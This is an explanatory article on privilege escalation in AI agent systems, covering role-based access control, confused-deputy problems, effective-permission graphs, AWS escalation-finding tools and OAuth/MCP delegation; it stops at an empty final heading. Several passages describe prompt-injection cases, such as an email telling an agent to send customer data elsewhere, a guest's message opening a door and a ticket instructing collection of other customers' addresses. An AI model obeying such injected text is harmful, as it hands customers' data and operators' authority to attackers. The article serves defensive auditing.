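# Privilege escalation in AI agent systems through misconfigured role-based access control

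## Roles, permissions and the parts of an agent system

An AI agent is a program that sends text to a large language model, treats the reply as a decision about what to do next, and carries out that decision by calling other software. Those calls look up orders, send email, change records or move money, and the system receiving each call has to allow or refuse it. Privilege escalation means gaining the use of permissions one was not granted. Agent systems are prone to it even when no password leaks and no code breaks, because the systems behind the agent may check only the agent's permissions. A person with few permissions can then have the agent do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

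Organisations mostly assign permissions by role. A role such as "support clerk" carries a set of permissions, and whoever holds the role gets them. *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that by 2010 most users in enterprises of 500 or more worked under such a scheme. The holder of a role need not be a person. Any identity that can hold permissions is a *principal*, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as the unit of accountability. Accountability suffers if the records name only the agent, because nobody can then tell from them which person was behind a request.

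### One request through a support agent

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, gives the example of a support agent that reads email and refunds payments. Suppose that such an agent also answers a chat window on a shop's website, and that a customer writes to say that her lamp arrived broken and she wants her money back. Systems differ in detail, but a common arrangement works like this:

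1. The *application*, here the website, checks who the customer is, usually by a password, and opens a session in her name. Nothing further along verifies the human being again.
2. The application passes her message to the *agent runtime*, the program that keeps the conversation, calls the model and runs the tools. The runtime checks the application's credential. The customer's name may travel along as a field in the message, but a field proves nothing by itself.
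3. The runtime sends the conversation to the *foundation model*, the general-purpose language model that picks the next step. The service that hosts the model checks the runtime's key. The model has no means of checking anybody: it takes in text and returns text, in this case a proposal to call the order-lookup tool with a certain order number.
4. The runtime runs the *tool*, a function that wraps some other system, and the tool queries the order database, one of the shop's *data stores*. The database checks the runtime's *service account*, an identity that software uses instead of a person. That account can usually read every customer's orders.
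5. With the order in hand, the model proposes a refund of a certain amount to a certain card. The payment provider checks the shop's key, which is as good for any other refund as for this one.
6. In some systems a *second agent* handles refunds above a limit. It checks, at best, that the message comes from the first agent, and then acts with permissions of its own.

Every check on this route can correctly succeed even though the customer's identity is lost after the second step. Mellafe Zuvic places the runtime and the tools inside the operator's trust boundary and the model outside it, as "an untrusted parser and planner". *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents the same kind of system as a graph. Its nodes are users, tools, files, databases and the agent, and an edge from one node to another represents permission to reach or influence it.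 The agent has its own edges, separate from those of the people it serves.

### Roles, sessions and attributes

David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn proposed the first formal model of role-based access control (RBAC) in 1992. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) set out the family of models that later standards draw on. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) turned these models into a draft standard, which became an American national standard in 2004 and was revised in 2012.

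The base model has users, roles, permissions and sessions. One relation, *UA*, assigns users to roles, and another, *PA*, assigns permissions to roles. Both are many-to-many. A session belongs to a single user, who activates in it some or all of the roles that he or she holds, and the permissions available in session *s* are the union of what the active roles carry:

$$\text{permissions}(s) = \bigcup_{r \,\in\, \text{roles}(s)} \{\, p : (p, r) \in PA \,\}$$

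Sessions let a user with a powerful role keep it inactive during ordinary work. An agent that runs all day under one service account with every role active loses that protection.

Roles can inherit permissions from other roles. In Sandhu and colleagues' hospital example, a physician has all the permissions of a health-care provider plus additional ones, and a primary-care physician has all the permissions of a physician. A permission added to a junior role therefore reaches every role that inherits from it, directly or through other roles.

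*Separation of duties* keeps apart permissions that together would allow fraud. Ferraiolo and colleagues express the static form as a set of roles and a number *n*, where nobody may hold *n* or more roles from the set. For example, an organisation might forbid any one person to hold three of the four roles in purchasing. The dynamic form lets a person hold conflicting roles but not activate them together, so a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor cannot approve corrections to her own open drawer.

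Both papers define a user as a human being and add that the concept extends to autonomous agents. This extension can create a problem for separation of duties, which Sandhu and colleagues warn breaks down once one individual has two user identifiers. An agent that takes a person's instructions comes close to being a second identifier. A clerk who may request payments but not approve them can ask an agent that holds the approving role to approve them for her. The access-control system detects no conflict because it treats the clerk and the agent as separate users.

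RBAC does not guarantee a sensible policy. Sandhu and colleagues say that a security officer could configure it to violate the principles it supports. They also leave control over sequences of operations, which agents routinely carry out, to other mechanisms.

*Attribute-based access control* (ABAC) grants or denies access based on properties of the requester, the resource and the situation. With RBAC, the shop can easily let clerks issue refunds, but limiting each customer to her own orders would require something like a separate role for every customer. ABAC needs only one rule, which compares the customer number in the session with the one on the order. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to build a defence for agents. They label each agent, tool and retrieval database with attributes, and write rules that allow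 an action, block it or refer it to the user. NIST describes ABAC as easy to set up but potentially complex to manage. RBAC should be easier to review, although Ferraiolo and colleagues did not require products to list a role's permissions, because many well-accepted products could not do so.

### Escalation, and two principles from 1975

Escalation is *vertical* when a principal gains rights of a higher rank, as when a customer gets the support agent to grant a refund that only a supervisor may approve. It is *horizontal* when a principal reaches what belongs to another of the same rank, as when the customer gets the agent to show her a stranger's order. *Lateral movement* means using access to one component to reach another, whatever the rank of the rights gained, for example going from the agent runtime to a payment system whose key the runtime holds.

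Ji and colleagues use a wider definition, under which an agent escalates whenever it takes an action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, even if the user could have taken that action herself. An agent that deletes its owner's files when she asked for a summary would count. This definition covers real harm, but applying it requires knowing the minimal set, which Ji and colleagues concede is often not known in advance. An auditor can settle the narrower question of whether somebody had permission by comparing the access with the permissions granted.

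Under the principle of *least privilege*, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their paper, because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. For an agent, least privilege has to apply to *effective permissions*, which include whatever the agent can do through other principals that it can instruct or act as.

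Their principle of *complete mediation* is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They add that this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and that any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check should be treated with suspicion, since the authority may have changed. The order database in the example appears to comply because it checks every query. But it identifies the service account as the source, and no component checks whether this customer may see this order.

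### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that ends up using its rights on behalf of someone who has fewer. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and a user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers gave the compiler a licence to write to its own directory so that it could record which language features people used in a statistics file there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the file for debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because its licence covered that directory.

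Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler cannot reject output files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot reject files in its own directory either, since somebody with legitimate access may want output in it, and a ban on the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. The problem, he concludes, is that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy later favoured *capabilities*, unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would not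 have a ticket for it.

Siu and colleagues restate the problem for agents. Let *R* be the set of edges in their permission graph. When an agent's action accesses a resource, a confused deputy occurs if

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R,$$

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. The user has no right to the resource, the agent has one, and the agent uses its own.

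In their example, an authenticated user asks to see all employee salaries. The user has no edge to the human-resources database, but the agent has one because it needs it for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the database checks for the agent's edge and returns the salaries, which the agent passes on to the user. The query would fail if the database checked for the user's edge instead. The same request would be legitimate from a payroll officer with her own edge to the database.

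The condition alone covers too much. Hardy's compiler met it whenever it wrote to its statistics file, because users had no right to write there, yet the engineers wanted the compiler to do so. A support agent also meets it when it checks an internal table of courier delays to tell a customer when her parcel will arrive. The salary query differs because the agent's right gives the user information she is not allowed to have, and the two edges do not record that difference. Siu and colleagues explain it in prose, saying that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions. An auditor can still use the condition to list every resource that the agent can reach and its users cannot, and then check that the agent has a reason to reach each one.

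Siu and colleagues class the confused deputy as a failure of *source authorization*, but their formula for that property tests only whether an instruction came from an authenticated source. The person asking about salaries is authenticated, so stricter logins would not protect the salary database. The framework's separate test for *data isolation* could stop the query, because it requires an edge from the source of each tool argument to the system that receives it.

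### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection*, unlike the salary example, involves tricking the model into following instructions in text that it reads as data. The developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which of it carries authority. Siu and colleagues define *indirect* injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. Both conditions are necessary, because some outside instructions do serve the task. A cooking agent should follow an online recipe that says to bake at 350°F, but an email that tells a summarising agent to send customer data elsewhere is an attack. In *direct* injection, the authenticated user writes the text to override the developer's instructions.

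Prompt injection lets more people exploit a confused deputy. A stranger who can get an email into the support queue may be able to use the shop's refund key without ever having an account there. Training the model to resist injection helps but does not always stop the attack. Ji and colleagues set up a smart home where guests could leave messages but only owners could open the front door, and used a model fine-tuned to resist injection. The attack remained practical when a guest's instruction to open the door appeared next to an owner's harmless request. Mellafe Zuvic assumes that injection will sometimes work and studies how the runtime handles the resulting call.

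### Wrong grants, faulty code and unsafe defaults

A *misconfiguration* is a wrong grant in software that works as designed, while a *vulnerability* is a fault in the software that lets somebody do what the design forbids. The salary database is an example of misconfiguration, and its operator can fix it by changing the agent's grant or the identity under which the query runs. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's tool for checking agents' payments had a vulnerability. It let through an amount that was not a number, because the comparison with the spending limit did not catch it, and he had to change the code to fix it.

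Hardy shows how granting a permission can make correct code wrong. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct until engineers added the licence. To notice the problem, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Likewise, adding a role to an agent's service account changes the behaviour of every tool that runs under that account, even though the tools' code stays the same.

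Unsafe defaults belong to neither class. The software does what its maker intended, so it has no fault in the usual sense, and the operator made no wrong grant because they never made a decision. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, of LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are frameworks for building agents and connecting them to services. All of them let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in a proposed call against a policy before the call runs. A well-formed refund to the wrong account would therefore go ahead if nothing else stopped it. This is one independent researcher's reading of specific versions of the code, and he tested no live service. He presents the gap as a documented design choice that leaves the checking to whoever builds the application, and he does not claim a CVE, the public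 catalogue number given to a recognised vulnerability.

*Basic Principles of Information Protection* also sets out the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system denies access by default and grants it only under stated conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that an error in a mechanism that grants access tends to refuse somebody who should get in, and that person complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. An agent framework that runs every well-formed call unless the developer has added a check fails in the second way. No CVE exists for this problem, so an operator who waits for a security advisory will not hear of it.

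## Mapping what each user and agent can reach

An operator cannot tell who can reach what from the role assignments alone. One entry lets a clerk read support tickets and another lets an agent issue refunds, but neither shows that the clerk can tell the agent to issue a refund. To find the clerk's effective permissions, an auditor has to combine the two entries and add any other connections between the clerk and other principals.

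The work has four steps:

1. List the principals, the credentials and the resources. Principals include employees, agents, service accounts and the automated pipelines that build and install software. For each password, key or *access token* (a short-lived credential that lets its holder act as a principal), record whose authority it carries, where it sits and when it expires. For each resource, record the operations separately, since reading a customer's record and deleting it are different permissions.
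2. Draw a graph with the principals and permissions as nodes. An edge leads from a principal to whatever it can use or control.
3. Follow the edges to compute everything that each principal can reach.
4. Subtract what the organisation granted to that principal. The remainder is the principal's *excess*, and somebody has to justify or remove each item in it.

### Four kinds of edge

Siu and colleagues' permission graph has one kind of edge for every right to reach or influence something. To compute escalation, it helps to separate four kinds, because they pass on different amounts of authority:

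- *May use a permission* links a principal to a permission that one of its roles carries.
- *May instruct* links a principal to an agent that acts on the principal's text.
- *May run code as* links a principal to an identity under which it can get its own code to run, for example because it may update an agent's program.
- *May read the credential of* links a principal to another whose password, key or token it can obtain.

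An instruct edge passes on only what the agent's tools expose. Suppose an agent's service account can read every file in the company's storage, but none of the agent's tools opens files. No request can make the agent fetch one, because the runtime has no tool to run. A run-code-as edge passes on everything the credential permits, since new code can call the storage service without going through the tools. Reading a credential gives the same access, and a copied key may also work from outside the operator's systems until it expires or somebody revokes it.

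Some agents have a tool that executes commands or runs code written by the model. The auditor should draw a run-code-as edge for everyone who may instruct such an agent, because they can have it do anything code can do. The edge isn't needed if the tool runs the code in an isolated environment without the account's credential.

The computation is short enough to write down. For a principal *x*, let *G(x)* be the permissions that its roles carry, *I(x)* the agents it may instruct, and *C(x)* the principals that it may run code as or whose credentials it may read. Let *X(a)* be the permissions that agent *a*'s tools expose. The effective permissions of *x* are then

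$$E(x) = G(x)\;\cup \bigcup_{a \,\in\, I(x)} X(a)\;\cup \bigcup_{y \,\in\, C(x)} E(y),$$

and its excess is $E(x) \setminus G(x)$. The definition refers to itself because a principal that *x* controls may control others in turn. An auditor therefore starts with $E(x) = G(x)$ for everybody, applies the formula to every principal, and repeats until nothing changes. The process must end, since each round can only add permissions and there are finitely many to add. If one of an agent's tools can send messages to a second agent, *X(a)* also includes what the second agent's tools expose.

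### A worked example

A support agent runs under a service account with five permissions. The account can read tickets, customer records, all of the company's storage, and the model adapters in that storage, and it can issue refunds. (An *adapter* is a small set of weights that fine-tuning adds to a model.) The agent's tools only let it read tickets and customer records and issue refunds.

Ana is a support clerk whose role lets her read tickets, and she may instruct the agent. Through the agent, she can also read customer records and issue refunds, although nobody granted her those permissions. She can't reach storage or the adapters because no tool gives access to them.

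Ben, a developer, has none of the five permissions, so a conventional access review would overlook him. But he is allowed to update the agent's code, so he can write a version that uses the service account for anything the account is permitted to do, which would give him all five. The total excess is seven.

The operator can bring this down in stages. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

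| Change | Ana's excess | Ben's excess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Remove the account's access to storage | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Have the application enforce the user's own rights | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Require a second person to approve code changes | 0 | 0 (acting alone) | 0 |

Removing the agent's access to storage also removes its access to the adapters, and its tools still work because none of them used either. Ana keeps her two extra permissions after this change because the agent needs them for its work. She loses them once the application checks her own rights before each tool runs. Ben keeps his remaining three because he can change the code that contains the check. A check in the database would be harder for him to remove.

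If the operator has time for only one change, requiring approval for code changes would reduce the total from seven to two, whereas adding the application's check would leave five, all of them Ben's. However, this count gives the adapters the same weight as the tickets, although a company might lose far more if someone copied its adapters.

An ordinary edge in the graph means that one principal can do something alone, but an approval rule requires two. The auditor can account for this by deleting Ben's edge and rerunning the computation with Ben and his reviewer treated as a single principal. Together they can still reach three permissions. The auditor should also check that Ben cannot bypass the reviewer by switching the rule off, reading the reviewer's credential, or instructing an agent that has the right to approve.

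An excess is not always a mistake. The company may well want Ana to see customer records when she handles a complaint. In that case, it should grant her the permission through her role, so that she loses it when she changes jobs.

### Edges that inventories miss

The calculation is only as accurate as the list of edges. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025, drawing on more than 100 contributors. The patterns under the third entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), make a useful checklist for finding those edges. In its launch post, OWASP wrote of the agents in the incidents behind this entry that "leaked credentials let them operate far beyond their intended scope".

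Inherited authority is easy to overlook because an inventory usually records only the agent's own role. OWASP's guide *Agentic AI* (2025) warns that agents can "inherit excessive permissions from user sessions or service tokens". If an administrator starts an agent from her own session, the agent may hold her authority for as long as it runs. The auditor should draw a credential edge from the agent to her, then check who else can instruct the agent while it holds that authority.

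The guide also covers what it calls non-human identities, such as machine accounts and agents' keys, which may lack the session-based oversight that people's logins get. An inventory that starts from the staff directory will miss these accounts.

A training scenario by Snyk, a security company, contains two more ASI03 patterns. An operations agent patches cloud infrastructure and keeps the credentials in its memory for convenience. Later, a user called Jake sends a request through a data-visualisation agent, and the operations agent accepts it because it comes from another agent. Jake also gains access to the stored credentials because nothing cleared the memory between tasks. An inventory might list only Jake's edge to the visualisation agent, but the graph also needs an instruct edge from Jake to the operations agent and a credential edge from Jake to the identity whose credentials are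 stored in memory.

PointGuard AI, which sells agent security products, adds synthetic identities in its summary *OWASP ASI03*, in which an attacker registers an agent under a name such as "Admin Helper" and other agents trust it. The right to register an agent therefore gives its holder an instruct edge to every agent that trusts newcomers. PointGuard AI also recommends limiting credentials to one task and a fixed time so that stale tokens can't be used. An auditor can look for tokens that outlast the job they were issued for, because each one is an edge that should have disappeared.

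Ana's edge belongs in the graph even though she doesn't need to trick the agent, just as the user who asked about salaries didn't. OWASP's guide describes a confused deputy as an agent that somebody tricks, which could lead an auditor to look only for attackers.

Prompt injection can give instruct edges even to people who never log in. In the example, a customer who can file a ticket but has none of the five permissions would gain three, raising the initial total from seven to ten. An auditor could reasonably mark such edges as uncertain because the injection may fail, but leaving them out means assuming that it always fails. To find them, the auditor can list every mailbox, document store and database that an agent reads and check who can write to each, which may include other agents.

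Published attacks have used such connections. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 attacks on applications built on language models, from February 2023 to January 2026, and recorded which of seven stages each went through, from the first injection to the final harm. One stage is lateral movement, which they define as spread from the point of entry to further agents, users, applications or systems. They found it in none of the three attacks from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

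That makes 11 of 36, all among the 22 attacks with four or more stages, so half of these longer attacks included lateral movement. (The paper's breakdown by period adds up to 22, though the abstract has "at least twenty-one".) Brodt and colleagues attribute four of the 11 to abuse of permissions. In the others, the malicious instructions spread by routes such as outgoing email, shared code repositories and messages between agents, which is why permission to write to a shared store belongs in the graph.

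Brodt and colleagues chose prominent research demonstrations and real incidents, so 11 in 36 is not the share of attacks on deployed agents that spread. Their list gives each attack's target and route, but not whether the vendor has since fixed the problem. They also use "privilege escalation" to mean *jailbreaking*, getting a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. Their counts for that stage therefore don't measure how often an attacker gained permissions.

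### Software that computes the paths

Real configurations are much larger than the Ana and Ben example. In *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2023) examined two from companies that use Amazon Web Services (AWS). These averaged 204 users, groups, roles and services, with about 18,000 connections between them. The paper, since revised with tests from 2026, describes a program, also called TAC, for finding escalation paths in such configurations.

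TAC represents a configuration as a *permission flow graph*. A flow from one entity to another means that the second can receive the first's permissions, and each flow is either enabled or disabled. The program first passes permissions along the enabled flows until nothing changes, as in the formula above. It then considers that some permissions let their holder enable further flows. For an untrusted entity *u* and a target permission *l*, it looks for a sequence

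$$G_0 \xrightarrow{\;p_1\;} G_1 \xrightarrow{\;p_2\;} \cdots \xrightarrow{\;p_n\;} G_n, \qquad p_i \in A_{i-1}(u), \quad l \in A_n(u),$$

where $G_i$ is the configuration after step *i* and $A_i(u)$ is the set of permissions that *u* then has. At every step, *u* uses a permission it already has to enable a flow, and at the end it has the target.

Hu and Khurshid illustrate this with a simplified version of the 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a virtual server whose role did not allow it to read the stored data but did allow it to take on a second role that could. Someone checking only whether the first role could read customer data would have missed this route.

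To learn which permissions can enable flows, Hu and Khurshid went through the more than 14,000 operations that AWS supports and grouped the relevant ones into 219 templates. They sort the templates into five categories:

- In *permission request* (15 templates), a principal changes its own grants, for example by attaching a new policy to itself.
- In *permission delegation* (149), it gets a service to change what some other entity may do.
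- In *permission inheritance* (6), it joins a group or takes on a role that already has the permissions.
- In *code execution* (42), it changes code that runs under another identity, as Ben does.
- In *credential takeover* (7), it creates a new key for another principal or resets that principal's password.

An auditor working by hand can also use this list. Credential takeover doesn't require finding an account's existing key if someone can issue a new one, so the right to create keys should have the same edge as the right to read them. Real cases of code execution exist on commercial cloud AI platforms, not just in research examples.

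Hu and Khurshid compared TAC with three publicly available tools, PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining. They ran the tools on 500 synthetic configurations, the 31 small ones in a public collection called IAM Vulnerable, and the two real ones. Each configuration contained at least one escalation path, and the table gives the share that each tool missed.

| Tool | Synthetic (500) | IAM Vulnerable (31) | Real (2) |
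|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tools miss escalations because of how they work. Pacu checks a configuration against 21 known patterns and Cloudsplaining against a similarly limited set, so both miss paths that combine steps in an unfamiliar way. PMapper follows chains of users and roles, but according to Hu and Khurshid it leaves out code execution, delegation and credential takeover. If so, it would not report somebody in Ben's position. The escalations in the two real configurations took five or more steps, and no rival tool found either.

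TAC's perfect score deserves some caution, because its developers designed the test. A language model generated the synthetic configurations from AWS documentation and earlier catalogues of attacks, and TAC's templates come from some of the same documentation. The researchers checked the generated paths by hand, but a path that nobody has yet described could be missing from both the test and the templates. Two real configurations, whose details are confidential, are also too few to support a general rate. The rival tools' failure matters more to an operator, because a clean report from one of them evidently does not mean that no path exists.

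In 2023, Ilia Shevrin and Oded Margalit described the effect of each AWS operation in logical formulas and used a model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a system, to look for a sequence of operations that ends in an attack. Hu and Khurshid could not compare their own results with those of this software because it is not public. They say that it mainly covers 21 known methods and that the number of states to search can become unmanageably large. TAC took less than 40 seconds on the larger of the two real configurations.

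An outside assessor may not be able to see the whole configuration, so Hu and Khurshid built a version of TAC that asks the customer, one question at a time, whether a given entity has a given permission. The customer may decline to answer. This version missed 57% of the synthetic escalations with at most 10 questions and 27% with 100. It found both real escalations within 60 questions. These tests used simulated customers. A real customer might decline to answer the questions that would reveal an escalation, and finding none after a short interview is weak evidence of safety.

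### What a static graph cannot show

Cloud analysis tools start from the cloud provider's records. Ana's right to chat with the support agent is probably stored in the application's own settings, which such a tool would not read, and no cloud record lists the customers whose text can reach the agent, so the auditor has to add these instruct edges by hand. TAC also covers only AWS. Hu and Khurshid expect their method to work on Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, but each would first need new templates.

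Even a direct edge from a principal to a permission can be hard to get right. *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on access in AWS, lists five layers that together determine what a principal may do: policies attached to the principal, policies attached to the resource, limits for a whole organisation, caps on what one principal can ever receive, and restrictions on a temporary session. An auditor who reads only the policies attached to the agent's account may draw an edge that a limit elsewhere blocks, or miss one that the resource's policy grants. Hu and Khurshid's propagation rule only adds permissions, so whoever builds the graph has to account for such limits before the computation starts.

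A graph also describes the system at only one moment. The credentials in Snyk's scenario entered the agent's memory during an earlier task, so an inventory taken before that task would not have included them. *SkyEye* similarly criticises tools that look for static misconfigurations as poor at modelling attack paths that involve several principals and arise at runtime. Only a test on the live system can show whether the operator's monitoring would detect somebody using a path.

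Permissions are coarse as well. "May issue refunds" is a single node, whatever the amount and whoever receives the money. Combining permissions that are each harmless can also cause harm. OWASP's guide gives the example of an agent that fetches sensitive data with one tool and then places it in a response that the user can see, even though each tool enforces its own restrictions. A list of effective permissions would include both tools but would not show that using them together can expose the data.

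The graph goes out of date whenever someone assigns a role, adds a tool or changes an agent's code. Hu and Khurshid suggest running the analysis on every change to the access configuration before the change takes effect. For an agent system, the analysis should also run when the agent's tools change, since a new tool that opens files would give Ana access to everything in storage if the service account could still read it.

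## Deciding whose permissions the agent uses

Ana gained her two extra permissions because the support agent uses its own service account for everyone's requests. An operator can change this by sending her requests under her own identity, or by allowing only actions permitted for all three of Ana, the agent and the task.

### Three designs and one request

With a *shared service account*, all users' requests reach a resource under one identity. Some widely used connectors for agents work this way. They follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which an *MCP client* in the agent runtime calls tools offered by an *MCP server*. The blog post *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) gives the MCP servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe as examples, each running with one credential for the whole process.

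With *delegated permissions*, the agent uses the rights of the person who asked, so a query succeeds only if that person could have run it themselves.

The *intersection* design also holds the agent to its own grants and to what the task needs. For a user *u*, an agent *a* and a task *t*, the allowed permissions are

$$\text{Allowed}(u, a, t) = G(u) \cap G(a) \cap T(t),$$

where *G* is still the set of permissions that a principal's roles carry, and *T(t)* is the set that the task may use. It would be a mistake to put Ana's effective permissions *E(u)* in place of *G(u)*. They already include the refunds she can get by instructing the agent, so the formula would approve the very excess it is supposed to remove.

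Suppose Ana's role now also lets her read customer records and close tickets. The agent's account can read tickets and customer records and issue refunds. Ana asks the agent to handle a complaint about a broken lamp. For such a task, the company's policy allows reading the ticket and the record of the customer who filed it, refunding the lamp's price, and closing the ticket.

| Permission | Ana | Agent | Task | Result |
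|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the lamp ticket | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Read the lamp customer's record | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Read other customers' records | yes | yes | no | refused |
| Refund the lamp | no | yes | yes | refused |
| Close the ticket | yes | no | yes | refused |

A shared account would allow every action in the table except closing the ticket, and full delegation would allow every action except the refund. The intersection of the two allows only the actions in the first two rows. Ana can still close the ticket herself and ask a supervisor for the refund.

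The row about other customers matters if the ticket contains an injected instruction to collect their addresses. Ana may read those records, so delegation alone would let the agent fetch them for the attacker. The task set prevents this because it covers only one customer. The application has to finalize the task set before the model reads the ticket, or text in the ticket could widen it.

### Delegation, step by step

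The usual standard for delegation on the web is OAuth, which lets a person authorise one program to use another on her behalf without giving it her password. An *authorisation server* issues the tokens. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define *token exchange*, an extension that lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next service. For Ana's request, it could work like this:

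1. *Sign-in.* Ana signs in to the company's identity provider, the system that holds staff accounts. The agent runtime receives a signed token that names Ana as the *subject* and the runtime as the *audience*, meaning the service that should accept it.
2. *Consent.* Ana agrees that the agent may act for her within certain OAuth scopes, which limit the interfaces a token can be used for. In a company, an administrator may agree for all staff.
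3. *Exchange.* The runtime sends Ana's token to the authorisation server as the *subject token*, with an *actor token* that identifies the agent. It also names the service it wants to call and the scope it needs. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can include a *may_act* claim that names who may.
4. *New token.* The server issues a token with Ana as subject, the agent as actor, the order service as audience, a narrow scope and an expiry time. In an example that Jones and colleagues give, the new token lasts one minute.
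5. *Check at the resource.* The order service verifies the signature, expiry time, audience and scope. It then looks up whether Ana may see this order.

The final lookup is easy to leave out. A scope limits what the token can do, but it doesn't add permissions to Ana's role. If the payment service checked only for a refund scope, it would issue refunds for Ana even though her role doesn't allow them.

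In step 3, the runtime should have to prove its own identity. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. The exchange also doesn't link the new token to Ana's original, so revoking the original may leave the new one working until it expires. This is a good reason to keep the new token's lifetime short.

The standard distinguishes delegation from *impersonation*. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only Ana, so the order service cannot distinguish the agent from her. A delegation token also names the agent in an *act* claim, which lets the service record both names and apply the agent's own limits, as the intersection requires. A request with a subject token but no actor token can only produce impersonation. Even with both, the authorisation server decides whether to include the agent's name, so the operator should check for it in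 an issued token.

The runtime should also avoid asking for one token that covers several services. A request for a set of scopes at a set of targets asks for every combination:

$$\text{requested rights} = \text{scopes} \times \text{targets}.$$

A request for "read" and "write" at both the order service and the payment service covers four rights. If the task only has to read orders and write a refund, two separate tokens with one right each would be enough.

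Scopes can also build up over time. Under the Model Context Protocol's draft specification, a server refuses a request if the token lacks a required scope, and lists the scopes the operation needs. The client then asks for a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. This avoids repeated prompts, but an agent that runs all day could end up with every scope it has needed. The operator can prevent this by having the runtime discard its tokens after each task.

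A user's consent to one program can end up authorizing another. Some MCP servers are *proxies*, which connect many clients to another company's service under a single client identifier. Once Ana has approved that identifier, the company's login page may not ask her again when an attacker's client connects through the same proxy. The attacker could then act as Ana, making the proxy a confused deputy. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires such a proxy to ask for consent separately for each client before it sends the user on to the other company.

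Large organisations have found repeated consent prompts hard to manage. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension moves the decision to the identity provider, so staff sign in once and can then use every server the company has approved. InfoQ (2026) reported that the extension had become stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta had adopted it. Users no longer have to judge each request, but an administrator who approves too broad a scope grants it to everyone the policy covers.

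Tokens still have no uniform way to record that an agent is acting for somebody. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards provide parts such as the *act* claim but do not define how to use them consistently across token types. The document is an individual proposal, so an operator combining products from several vendors has to test whether each token exchange preserves the agent's identity.

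### Passing a token on unchanged

An MCP server could avoid token exchange by forwarding the token it received. Suppose Ana's runtime calls an order-lookup server, which sends the same token to the company's order service. MCP's documentation calls this *token passthrough*.

For passthrough to work, the order service must either ignore the token's audience or accept tokens meant for several services. Either option lets one service use a token that a person gave to another. An attacker who took over a calendar connector could collect the tokens that staff send it and use them to read orders. Anyone holding such a token could also call the order service directly, bypassing any rate limits and request checks in the MCP server. According to Model Context Protocol, the order service's logs may also attribute a forwarded request to a source other than the server that sent it, which makes incidents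 harder to investigate.

*Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires a server to reject any token that was not issued for it. The server must not pass a client's token on to another service, and needs a separate token from that service's authorisation server to call it. Clients must name the intended server whenever they request a token, but the token is bound to that server only if the authorisation server supports this feature, so the receiving server still has to check that the token was issued for it.

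Some products break the rule deliberately. Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* acknowledges that its MCP server passes tokens through to the services behind it. It explains that many companies' existing services need the user's identity to apply access controls and keep customers' data apart. Replacing Ana's token with a shared account would not meet this need, because it would remove her limits altogether. Token exchange can meet it, because the new token keeps Ana as the subject and changes only the audience, but it requires an authorisation server that supports the exchange and that the order service accepts.

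A server can also comply with the ban on passthrough and still lose Ana's identity if it calls the order service with its own credential. peteski22 argues that MCP's earlier specification encouraged this, because it prohibited passthrough without giving a standard way to authenticate to the service behind the server. Authorisation remains optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output are supposed to take their credentials from their environment. Even if a server complies with MCP, an auditor still needs to check whose credential it uses to call other services.

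### Choosing a design

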